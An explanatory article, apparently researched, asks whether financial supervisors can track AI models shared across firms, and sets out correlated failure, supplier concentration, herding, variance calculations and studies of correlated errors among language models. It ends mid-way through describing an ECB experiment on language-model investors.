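# Can financial supervisors see which AI models a whole sector depends on?

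## What is sector-wide visibility, and why is checking each firm not enough?

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and investment firms. They mostly examine artificial intelligence (AI) one firm at a time, asking whether a bank understands its model, how it tested the model, and who is responsible for mistakes. Sector-wide visibility is a supervisor's ability to tell which AI models many firms are using at once, and which of those firms depend on the same model, supplier or data. Some dangers of AI in finance arise only through that shared dependence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has written about them since 2017.

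Suppose that forty lenders in one country each use an AI tool to score loan applications. Each lender tests its tool on its own past loans, records the tool's limits and puts somebody in charge of it. An examiner visits each lender, reviews the tests and passes the tool. Everybody has done their job properly, but the lenders bought their tools from six software companies, and five of the six built their product on one developer's large model, so thirty-three lenders depend on that model. Then the developer updates the model, and it begins to misread the income of self-employed applicants. All thirty-three lenders start turning away sound borrowers. Reading all forty files a month earlier would not have revealed the shared model, because the files named only the software companies and recorded that each tool had passed.

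The case is invented, but it could happen under current rules. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued in April 2026, each bank is responsible for its own models. The agencies advise a bank to assess its models together as well as individually, because models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods can go wrong at the same time. The forty lenders have almost exactly this problem, but the agencies apply the idea to models within a single bank. They also note that vendors may keep code, data and methods to themselves, so a lender may not know what its own tool runs on.

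The guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) because both are new and changing fast. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of these systems would follow.

### The terms

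The US agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. In the debate about AI, the word also covers systems that write text or computer code.

An AI use case is one task that one firm uses an AI system for, such as scoring loan applications. Use cases and models do not match one to one. A bank that uses a single language model to summarise complaints and to write software has two use cases and one model, but a list of its use cases alone could hide that they share a model. A list of use cases across a whole sector could hide shared models in the same way. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), research published by the European Central Bank in November 2026 similarly found that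 two institutions can use one technology quite differently and still share the risks that come with it.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that one developer trains and many users adapt. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) explains that most non-specialist firms lack the expertise, time and computing power to train one from scratch, so they refine one that is already trained.

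A firm inventory is one firm's list of the models or AI use cases it runs. US agencies describe keeping one as common industry practice. *SS1/23* (2023), from the PRA, the British bank supervisor, sets out the principle that banks with approved internal capital models should keep one too. A supplier register lists firms' contracts with technology providers. It may not name the AI model behind a contract, and in the example of the forty lenders it could easily list only the six software companies. A sector-wide inventory would hold records of deployed models from many firms in a common format, and a supervisor would either keep the records or link them.

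Supervisors also distinguish microprudential supervision, which concerns the soundness of single firms, from macroprudential supervision, which concerns the stability of the whole system. The forty examiners were doing microprudential work. Noticing the thirty-three shared dependencies is a macroprudential task, though the individual firms hold the facts needed for it.

### Three dangers that can occur separately

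People often speak of correlated failure, supplier concentration and herding in one breath. Each of them can occur without the others.

Correlated failure means errors or outages that hit several firms together because they share a cause, which could be similar training data rather than a common supplier. In its account of the FSB's first report on the subject, FIA (2017), a trade body for the futures industry, highlighted a warning that models firms were training during a period of low volatility might suggest poor actions in a serious downturn. For example, twenty lenders might each build a default model in-house, with their own staff and software, using data from the same ten quiet years. If a recession followed, all twenty could have set aside too little for losses, even though they shared no AI supplier and had not rushed to lend at the same time, having made the loans at different points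 over a decade.

Supplier concentration is the reliance of many firms on one or a few providers. It can last for years without doing harm. For example, fifty insurers might use one developer's language model to draft letters and search their own manuals. This does no harm as long as the service works, and it does not affect the insurers' investment decisions. The FSB judged in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the effect on market correlations is likely to be minimal if firms use language models mainly for internal work of this kind.

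How much the concentration matters when the service stops also depends on criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly a firm's essential operations would suffer if the service failed. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply the firm could replace it. An insurer would be inconvenienced if it had to go back to writing its own letters for a week, but it would be in crisis if it could not process claims. The firm may also be unable to see the provider. An nth-party provider is a supplier to a firm's supplier, and the firm may have no contract with it. The developer of the foundation model is an nth-party provider to the forty lenders.

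Herding means that firms take the same action at the same time, such as selling the same asset. It is much older than AI. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* reports three examples given by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission: the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, certain stocks in the dot-com bubble, and subprime mortgages before 2008. The dot-com stocks are the clearest example, because investors crowded into the same shares without needing a common AI model or a computer failure. Subprime lending is less clear, because the finance industry relied so heavily on the ratings of three agencies.

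Herding can happen without anyone making a mistake. A fund that sells falling bonds to stay within its own risk limit can be acting sensibly, but trouble comes when a hundred other funds do the same that afternoon.

The three can occur together. The thirty-three lenders depend on one developer, their tools make errors in the same week, and a self-employed borrower rejected by one lender is rejected by another too.

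### How the concern arose

The FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* stated this worry officially in November 2017. The report described data on usage as "largely unavailable" and called itself horizon-scanning, but it explained two of the dangers clearly. If a major provider of AI tools became insolvent or had an operational breakdown, many financial institutions could be disrupted at once. And if an important group of institutions relied on the same data sources and algorithmic strategies, a shock could hit the group "as if it were a single node", even if it consisted of hundreds or thousands of legally separate firms.

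But they also noted that many traders developing different applications could make markets more varied. Earlier FSB work had found no evidence that the algorithms or portfolios of robo-advisers (automated investment advice services) were converging. They added that without data on how widely firms use AI, observers may blame AI for market movements and misread what caused a shock, so the data would be useful even if AI turns out to be harmless.

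Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, went further into the mechanism. Both were then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their subject was deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple computing units, and they argued that its broad adoption might over time increase uniformity, interconnectedness and gaps in regulation. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, summarises their five pathways in plain words:

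- Firms that build models on the same datasets will tend to get closely matching predictions.
- The design of the models may make them oversensitive, or lead them to settle on the same strategies.
- Lightly regulated start-ups may adopt the technology faster than banks, which would draw activity towards places where supervisors see less.
- Algorithms at different firms may come to coordinate, and regulators may be able to recognise this only afterwards.
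- Standardised virtual assistants may steer the clients of many firms towards the same choices, perhaps across a whole class of assets.

Gensler and Bailey also wrote of "monocultures" of model design, in which many decision-makers use the same or very similar models. All of this was a hypothesis about a future stage of adoption. A columnist objected, in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, that the risks were already present in traditional quantitative investing. This seems right, but it addresses only whether the danger is new, not how large it is.

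By November 2024 the FSB had listed four vulnerabilities: dependence on outside providers in concentrated markets; market correlations; cyber attacks; and weaknesses in models, data quality and governance. The first two correspond fairly closely to supplier concentration and herding. The FSB did not list correlated failure separately. It covered disruption from a shared service under outside providers. Under market correlations, it warned that models with similar training data could make similar errors in lending and insurance pricing as well as in trading. It said firms might end up with the same models and data because they imitate one another, because a widely used model may improve with use, and because there may be few acceptable alternatives. Developers may not disclose their training data, so firms can rely on the same source without knowing it.

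The FSB again acknowledged that AI could instead reduce correlations if it helped investment firms build properly customised strategies. Its main complaint was still that national authorities tended to have only irregular snapshots of AI use at narrow groups of institutions.

The most systematic classification so far comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body responsible for macroprudential oversight. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five familiar sources of systemic risk:

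- Liquidity mismatches arise when institutions owe money at short notice but hold assets that they cannot sell quickly.
- Common exposures arise when many institutions face the same risk.
- Interconnectedness is the web of claims through which one institution's trouble reaches others.
- Lack of substitutability arises when a critical service has very few suppliers. Their example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that brought down millions of Windows devices in July 2024 (the report prints 2025).
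- Leverage, meaning heavy reliance on debt, magnifies both booms and busts.

They then list eleven existing features of AI and two potential ones, and mark which of these five sources of risk each feature could create or amplify. Monitoring difficulty comes first and is the only feature they connect with all five. The developers of a complex system may not have an accurate overview of it, its users may be unable to check that it does what they intend, and authorities may be unable to check that it complies with the rules. Exposures then build up through clients of clients, and firms and authorities may discover only in a crisis that a failed service has no replacement. Concentration among providers and uniformity of models come next, each connected with four sources.

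Cecchetti and colleagues make a point about uniformity that applies to the forty lenders. Traditional stress tests trace contagion through a matrix of who owes how much to whom. Two banks that have never lent to each other have a zero in that matrix, but they may still run the same model and fail at the same time.

The ranking should be treated with some caution. The executive summary, which the authors heavily edited from a draft by Google's NotebookLM, lists the features "in order of importance". In the body of the report, however, the authors explain that they have not yet addressed the intensity of the risks, and that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. They call their list speculative and incomplete. It identifies where harm could come from but does not measure how much harm to expect. The concern has persisted. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet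 on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, who heads both the European Central Bank and the ESRB, said that the growth of AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across multiple institutions.

### What a supervisor would have to know

To detect conditions that could cause a correlated failure, a supervisor would have to know what each firm's tool is built on. For the forty lenders, it would need the foundation model, its version and the date of each update, not just the name of the software company. For the twenty lenders with in-house models, it would need to know what training data they used and which years the data cover. The supervisor would also need dated, comparable records of errors and outages from many firms to tell a common fault from a series of separate ones.

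To assess supplier concentration, supervisors need different information: who provides what to whom, including indirect (nth-party) providers, and how critical and replaceable each service is. A simple count of customers would treat the fifty insurers that use AI for letters the same as fifty banks that could not make payments without it. In 2025 the FSB suggested indicators of this concentration, including the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group, the number of systemically important institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations, and the cost and time of switching.

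Herding is harder to detect because it depends on how firms behave. A supervisor would have to know which models influence trading or lending decisions, what goals firms have set for them and how far the models act without a person's approval, and then connect this with the firms' actual trades and loans. Few of the authorities that answered the FSB's 2025 survey collected data on AI-related market correlations, and the FSB found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. Direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact, were not available, so the FSB proposed proxies, starting with a count of the institutions that use each of the widely used pre-trained models.

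## How does a shared model turn separate mistakes into one event?

Suppose that fifty banks each use an AI tool to screen payments for fraud, and that each tool has a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one tool will fail each year, whether the banks use fifty unrelated tools or fifty copies of the same one. But sharing a tool changes how the failures cluster. If the tools are unrelated, two or fewer will fail in more than nine years out of ten, whereas copies that always fail together will produce no failures in 98% of years and fifty in the other 2%. An examiner who visited the banks one by one would find the same 2% risk at each bank in both cases.

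### How much bunching a given correlation causes

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Each firm has a number that is 1 if its tool fails and 0 if it does not. If each tool's chance of failure is p, this number has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of p(1 − p). The correlation between two firms' numbers, r, measures how much more often the firms fail together than they would by chance. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The covariance of the two numbers is then r·p(1 − p).

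The variance of a total is the sum of each firm's own variance plus the covariance of every firm with every other firm. With n firms there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the number of failures has a variance of

n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of firms that fail:

p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The 1/n in the bracket reflects ordinary diversification, and it shrinks towards zero as more firms join. The part with r does not shrink, so the variance cannot fall below r·p(1 − p) however many firms there are.

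With fifty firms and p at 2%, the expected number of failures in every row of this table is one. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number in a typical year is from one.

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the number failing, out of 50 | The same as a share of the 50 firms | The share if there were 5,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
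| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 14% | 14% |

Having a hundred times as many firms cuts the spread to a tenth when r is 0, but barely reduces it when r is 0.3. The number of independent firms that would produce the same spread is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.3, fifty banks therefore produce the same spread as about 3.2 independent ones, and a million banks the same as about 3.3.

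The formula is simplified in that it gives every pair of firms the same correlation. In the earlier example, 33 of the 40 lenders depend on one developer, and they form 528 of the 780 possible pairs. The sector's average correlation could therefore be high even if the other seven lenders had nothing in common with any other lender.

How bad the worst year is also depends on more than p and the correlation r, so a supervisor who knew both exactly still could not work it out. Take two systems of fifty banks, both with p at 2% and r at 0.3. In the first, the tools behave like copies of a single tool in 30% of years and like unrelated tools in the rest, so all fifty banks fail together in 0.6% of years. In the second, the banks share a failure rate that varies smoothly from year to year (following a beta distribution), and all fifty fail together in fewer than one year in 100,000.

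Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of AI agents built on one foundation model and calculate the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes. This loss has a floor that remains however many agents there are. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the floor and that only reducing shared dependence can. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting their model to real data as the central open problem. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in their own names.

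### A tool that is better for each firm and worse for all

So far we have assumed that the shared tool is exactly as reliable as the tools it replaced, but in practice firms are likely to converge on a tool because it is better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that the group can still make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one firm that uses it alone. This can happen in normal operation, without a crisis or an unexpected shock.

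In a hypothetical case, two banks each want to hire one analyst from the same three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. The banks choose in random order. A shared screening tool ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. A bank's own interviewers are less accurate, ranking her first 55% of the time, second 30% and last 15%.

If both banks use the tool, the second bank takes the next name on the same list. The tool ranks the best candidate first 70% of the time and second 15% of the time, so one of the banks hires her 85% of the time. If both banks rely on their own interviewers, the first bank misses her 45% of the time, but the second bank then judges the remaining two candidates independently and prefers her 70% of the time. One of them therefore hires her 86.5% of the time. The interviewers are less accurate than the tool, but they produce a better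 result because the second bank can correct the first bank's mistake.

Neither bank has a reason to give up the tool while its rival keeps it, though, because its own chance of hiring her would fall from 42.5% to 38%. The pair's loss is small in this example, and it would disappear with other numbers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox can occur, not that it usually does.

A lending market offers a similar second chance, since a sound borrower whom one lender turns away can try another. In October 2026 the economists Maryam Farboodi, Péter Kondor and Pablo Kurlat published a theoretical model of this. As Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, they found that when lenders' screening errors become more alike, the credit market can divide and some borrowers pay more, even if no lender has become less accurate. This matters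 for supervision because a lender's own validation measures accuracy, which does not change in their model. They did not study any actual bank or AI product.

Researchers have also tried to measure the harm to individuals. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and co-authors with the main measure, outcome homogenisation, which they introduced in 2022. It measures how far separate systems, especially those that share components, fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if four lenders each wrongly reject 20% of sound applicants and their errors are independent, all four will reject 0.16% of those applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all four actually reject 4%, outcome homogenisation is 25.

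The measure needs outcomes for the same person at several firms, which are hard to get. It also needs to separate wrong rejections from right ones, because four competent lenders should all reject someone who plainly cannot repay. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) assembled real job-market records of 3 million applicants who submitted 4 million applications, all screened with one vendor's algorithms. They found that individuals received homogeneous outcomes. But applicants averaged only about 1.3 applications each, so any finding about repeated rejection has to come from the minority who applied more than once.

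### Rival models, same wrong answers

If every firm picked a different model, the problem might seem to go away. That depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. Using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, they took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They needed to look at errors alone because two good models will agree most of the time simply by being right.

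In the first collection, from Stanford's Helm project, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The second collection came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

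Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy also mattered. On Helm, the researchers estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on errors about 13 points more often than two average models, whereas a common developer adds only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a common developer does. The popular reading of the study, that capability matters more than common origin, therefore holds only on Helm.

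They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. A list of suppliers would have made the two models look unrelated.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, not how often both err at once, so it can't be used as r in the variance formula. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. As Kim and colleagues point out, some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and better models may prefer those. Exam questions also differ from loan files, so the figure may not apply to lending.

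*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to measuring r itself. A panel of nine language-model judges labelled about a thousand items, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the calculation that made fifty banks equivalent to three, an average of 0.39 makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

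Correlated errors can come from hard cases as well as from the models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest common pattern in the judges' errors accounted for 29% of the variation and tracked the difficulty of the items almost perfectly. A smaller pattern reflected how the researchers had asked the judges for a verdict. For lenders, this suggests that part of any measured correlation would come from borrowers who are hard for anyone to assess, and that changing supplier would not remove that part.

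Errors can be less than perfectly correlated even when every agent runs the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of separate runs of one model on the same forecasting questions. It was 0.83 for Mistral's model, 0.68 for GLM4 and 0.59 for Llama. Still, ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten such agents did no better than a single agent (68% of questions right, against 70%).

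There is little evidence that better models make less correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model, though their data could not distinguish shared training from other causes, such as a shared tendency to read instructions too literally. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Both studies used different tasks and measures from Kim and colleagues, so they don't show whether the 60% figure has since risen or fallen.

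A second model is therefore a weaker check than it looks. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines language models that read companies' annual filings for debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. The models in one such system receive the same selected passages and the same instructions. Their agreement shows that their answers are similar, but those answers can still be wrong.

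An error in a shared model causes losses only through each firm's own systems, so firms that use the same model do not necessarily make the same decisions. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives two examples of shared errors in insurance. A model that reads maps and images might misjudge one type of building across many insurers' portfolios, and a language model might mistake a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. An insurer with few such buildings would hardly be affected by the first error. Other insurers adjust the model on their own data or feed its output into different pricing formulas, so the same mistake can have different financial consequences.

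### A coupling formula for US banks

If r matters so much, a supervisor would want to estimate it from facts that firms can report. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, a paper on generative AI in US banking, proposes a formula for the correlation between the AI-driven decisions of any two banks:

correlation = baseline + δ × (bank 1 has adopted) × (bank 2 has adopted) × supplier overlap

The baseline covers what the two banks have in common apart from AI, such as exposure to interest rates. Each adoption term is 1 if the bank uses generative AI and 0 if it does not. Supplier overlap runs from 0 (no suppliers in common) to 1 (identical suppliers), and δ (delta) is the extra correlation that a complete overlap would add. Suppose δ is 0.2 and two banks have an overlap of one half. If both have adopted, their correlation rises by 0.1. If only one has, the product is 0 and their correlation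 does not rise. Kikuchi calls this effect algorithmic coupling.

Kikuchi assumed this relationship rather than estimating it. The paper contains no value for δ and no data on which banks share suppliers. It assumes δ is positive, which rules out the possibility that sharing a supplier makes no difference. The formula also adds no correlation between banks with different suppliers, which fits badly with the finding that rival models make many of the same mistakes.

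Kikuchi estimated a relationship between banks' profits and AI adoption. A bank counts as an adopter if its quarterly filing mentions any term on a list that includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor". The network links banks by size, so two banks with similar total assets get a strong link whatever technology they buy. A bank's return on equity tends to be higher when banks of similar size have adopted AI, with a coefficient of 0.68 for all banks and 3.13 for the largest quarter of banks.

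Kikuchi reads this as a sign that the biggest banks are becoming synchronised and could fail together. But the estimate measures how banks' profits rise when their peers adopt AI, which could happen because banks learn from each other or because large banks had good years for some other reason. It does not measure bank failures or decisions made by AI. Kikuchi concedes that the data do not show directly whether banks use similar models, and that data on supplier relationships would allow better estimates. The sample size is also a reason for caution, because Kikuchi reports complete data for 126 banks, which over 32 quarters makes at most 4,032 observations, yet the regression tables list 24,270.

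The formula is still useful because it shows what someone would need to find out. A sector-wide inventory could supply the adoption terms and the overlap, but estimating δ would also require records of errors.

### When one good model is the safer choice

Fifty different tools are not always safer than one. The expected number of failures is n times p, regardless of r. If sharing a tool lowers p, perhaps because its developer can afford far more testing than any single bank, expected losses fall too.

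Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the damage grows when failures coincide. If fifty failures do fifty times as much damage as one, any improvement in p makes the shared tool the better choice. The damage from badly drafted customer letters probably grows this way. Payment failures each do more damage when they coincide, because customers of the tenth bank to stop processing payments in the same week have fewer alternatives than the first bank's customers had.

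If damage rises with the square of the number of failures, fifty independent tools, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, cause an average of 1.98 units of damage a year. Shared tools whose failures have a correlation of 0.3 match that average only if each tool's chance of failing drops to about 0.25%, an eighth of the original. If the tools always fail together, it must drop to about 0.08%, a twenty-fifth of the original. The square is an arbitrary choice, but whenever damage grows faster than the number of failures, shared tools must fail less often than independent ones to do no more damage on average.

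When a sector uses several models, somebody has to use the second-best one. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, studies this trade-off between diversity and accuracy for farms rather than banks. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the common risk depends on concentration, which Belgaid measures with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.2 when five models have equal shares and 1 when one model has the whole market. Using nine families of models and data on five Moroccan cereal systems, Belgaid found that spreading farms evenly across the models reduced the modelled losses. However, for every crop, individual farms lost more accuracy on average than the limit set in the study.

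Spreading a sector across several models helps less when the models' errors are correlated. To return to the fifty banks, suppose two that use the same model have a correlation of 0.3 and two that use different models have a correlation of 0.2. With those correlations, moving a very large sector from one model to five equally used ones lowers the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.22. It would fall to 0.06 if different models' errors were independent. Evidence that rival models make similar errors therefore also supports the case for sharing, because a sector gives up less by settling on the best model.

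Hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues partly support this. The researchers simulated markets in which employers ranked real CVs with language models, then compared the results with human ratings of the candidates. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used one of the newest models from five companies, although these models' errors are more alike than those of a random selection. The newest models' accuracy outweighed their lower diversity, but that market still used five models, so the result is not evidence for sharing a single model.

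When twenty employers each picked a model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen by lottery. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. But when Kim and colleagues let employers fill a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who found work got employers they liked better under a single shared model than under diverse ones, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

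Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the commonly cited objections to it fail and that the others have some force but are not decisive in general. They doubt that monoculture raises the risk of one person being shut out everywhere. Their examples are decisions about individuals in hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, so their argument does not settle what happens when many banks make the same mistake at the same time.

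Concentration among developers could also have benefits. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, note that developers under strong competitive pressure may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market could lead them to take more account of accidents and misuse. They also list systemic risk from widespread use of one model among the disadvantages of concentration. A developer without serious rivals can more easily take time to test its models, but it also has less reason to fear losing customers if it doesn't. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities.

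Sharing a model is easiest to defend when it is much more reliable than the alternatives, when errors that hit many firms at once do about as much damage as the same errors occurring separately, and when the tests cover the conditions in which firms will use it. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because if the tests leave out a recession, the model is untested in a recession for every firm that uses it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* suggests measuring the trade-off for insurers by comparing a shared model with separately trained ones on the same portfolios, storm scenarios and pricing methods, then calculating how a common error changes each insurer's reserves.

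Supervisors would need to repeat such a calculation as conditions change. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) presents a theoretical model of two economies in which investment funds rely on algorithms whose forecasting errors are correlated to varying degrees. The funds amplify shocks if the correlation is above a certain threshold and dampen them if it is below. The threshold falls as the economy weakens, so a degree of similarity that is harmless in a good year could be too much in a bad one. A supervisor who measured similarity only in calm periods, against a fixed limit, would underestimate the risk.

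## Do firms that use the same models trade alike?

An investment firm that sells an asset because of a faulty model lowers the price for everyone else who holds it, whereas a lender that turns away sound borrowers because of a faulty model mostly hurts itself and those borrowers. If many investment firms share the model, their errors can add up in the market within minutes.

### From one signal to a falling market

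Suppose a hundred funds use the same language model to read economic news, and it misclassifies a routine central bank statement as a warning of recession. The funds send similar sell orders, and share prices fall by 2%. Many funds also have automatic risk limits. A volatility target cuts a fund's shareholdings when prices swing more widely, and a drawdown control sells shares once the fund has lost a set percentage from its peak. The first fall triggers some of these limits, including at funds that never used the language model, and the resulting sales push prices lower and trigger more limits.

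If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of κ (kappa) per cent, the total fall is the first fall multiplied by 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1. With κ at 0.5, the 2% fall becomes 4%. With κ at 0.8 it becomes 10%, and at 1 or more the successive falls don't shrink. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies this multiplier to automated wealth management, where κ grows with the share of the market that automated accounts hold, the proportion of them that run risk limits and how much they sell when they hit those limits. κ is smaller in deeper markets, which absorb orders more easily. The formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to the selling. Kohli's full simulation uses a more realistic rule, in which the effect of an order grows with the square root of its size, so a spiral tends to weaken as it goes on.

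Spirals like this happened before AI. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a formula for selling as prices fell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite that crash and the losses of quantitative funds in the summer of 2007. They argue that in both cases trading algorithms sold into falling prices, and that their designers had not allowed for other algorithms doing the same.

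They expect AI to strengthen procyclicality, the tendency of finance to amplify booms and busts. AI is good at finding the best available ways to measure and manage risk, so the firms that use it will come to see risk alike and respond to it alike. In good times they will all buy and lend, and after a shock they will all sell and withdraw credit. Smaller firms will rent their analysis from the few companies that can build the best systems, and will share those companies' blind spots.

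Danielsson and Uthemann add that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and try to survive on the other one. If so, a supervisor could watch firms trade quite differently from one another for years and learn little about what they would do when their survival was at stake.

The weak step in the argument is from shared beliefs to similar trades. A pension fund and a heavily indebted hedge fund can agree exactly on how risky a share is, but only one of them may need to sell it. Danielsson and Uthemann offer reasoning and precedents rather than measurements, so the size of the effect remains an open question.

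### Do language models follow the crowd?

Two funds may sell the same share on the same afternoon because one saw the other sell and copied it, or because both got the same reading of the news from the same model. Both cases are herding, and the price falls either way. Firms can only copy trades they can see, but a shared model can lead them to make the same trades even when those trades are secret. An inventory of models could warn a supervisor about the shared model but would be of little use against copying.

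In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders' decisions. Both work in the Federal Reserve System and wrote in their own names. They repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, this time with language models as the traders.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. In the fair-price version, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals, so traders always do best by following their own hints. In the slow-price version, the market maker thinks it unlikely that anything has happened to the asset and moves the price too little. After a run of purchases the asset is still cheap, so even a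 trader whose hint points to 0 can profit by copying the crowd and buying.

Hansen and Lee used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the fair-price version, the models followed their own hints in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the slow-price version, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never followed the crowd in either version. In the 9% of fair-price decisions where they traded regardless of their hint, they traded against the crowd.

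The contrast with people is smaller than it sounds. The professionals clearly followed the crowd in only about 5% of fair-price decisions and 6% of slow-price ones, and they often declined to trade.

The models' independence was also partly a mistake. Hansen and Lee (2026), a fuller report of the same study, found that copying earlier trades would have been profitable in about 37% of the slow-price decisions, but the models never did it. In one case, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 relied only on its hint, valuing the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either hint. Models from three companies all ignored earlier trades in this way and missed similar opportunities.

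When Hansen and Lee told the models which situations made copying profitable, the models copied in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. A trading firm would probably tune its models to get that higher payoff, so the untuned result is a poor guide to what firms will deploy. The models also had human habits. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the hint dropped from 99% to 51%.

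Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, studied a choice that depends on guessing what others will do. Fifty investors hold a fund, and thirty of them can either withdraw early or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. The payoff from staying is

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ (theta) is the strength of the economy and W is the number of investors who withdraw. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash, and the investors who stay bear the cost. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws and about 0.79 if the other 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if the others stay and leave if they leave. This is true for θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave whatever the others do, and above it everyone should stay.

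Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of investor. The Q-learning agents started with no information about the rules and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The language-model investors were thirty separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 model, all with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero.

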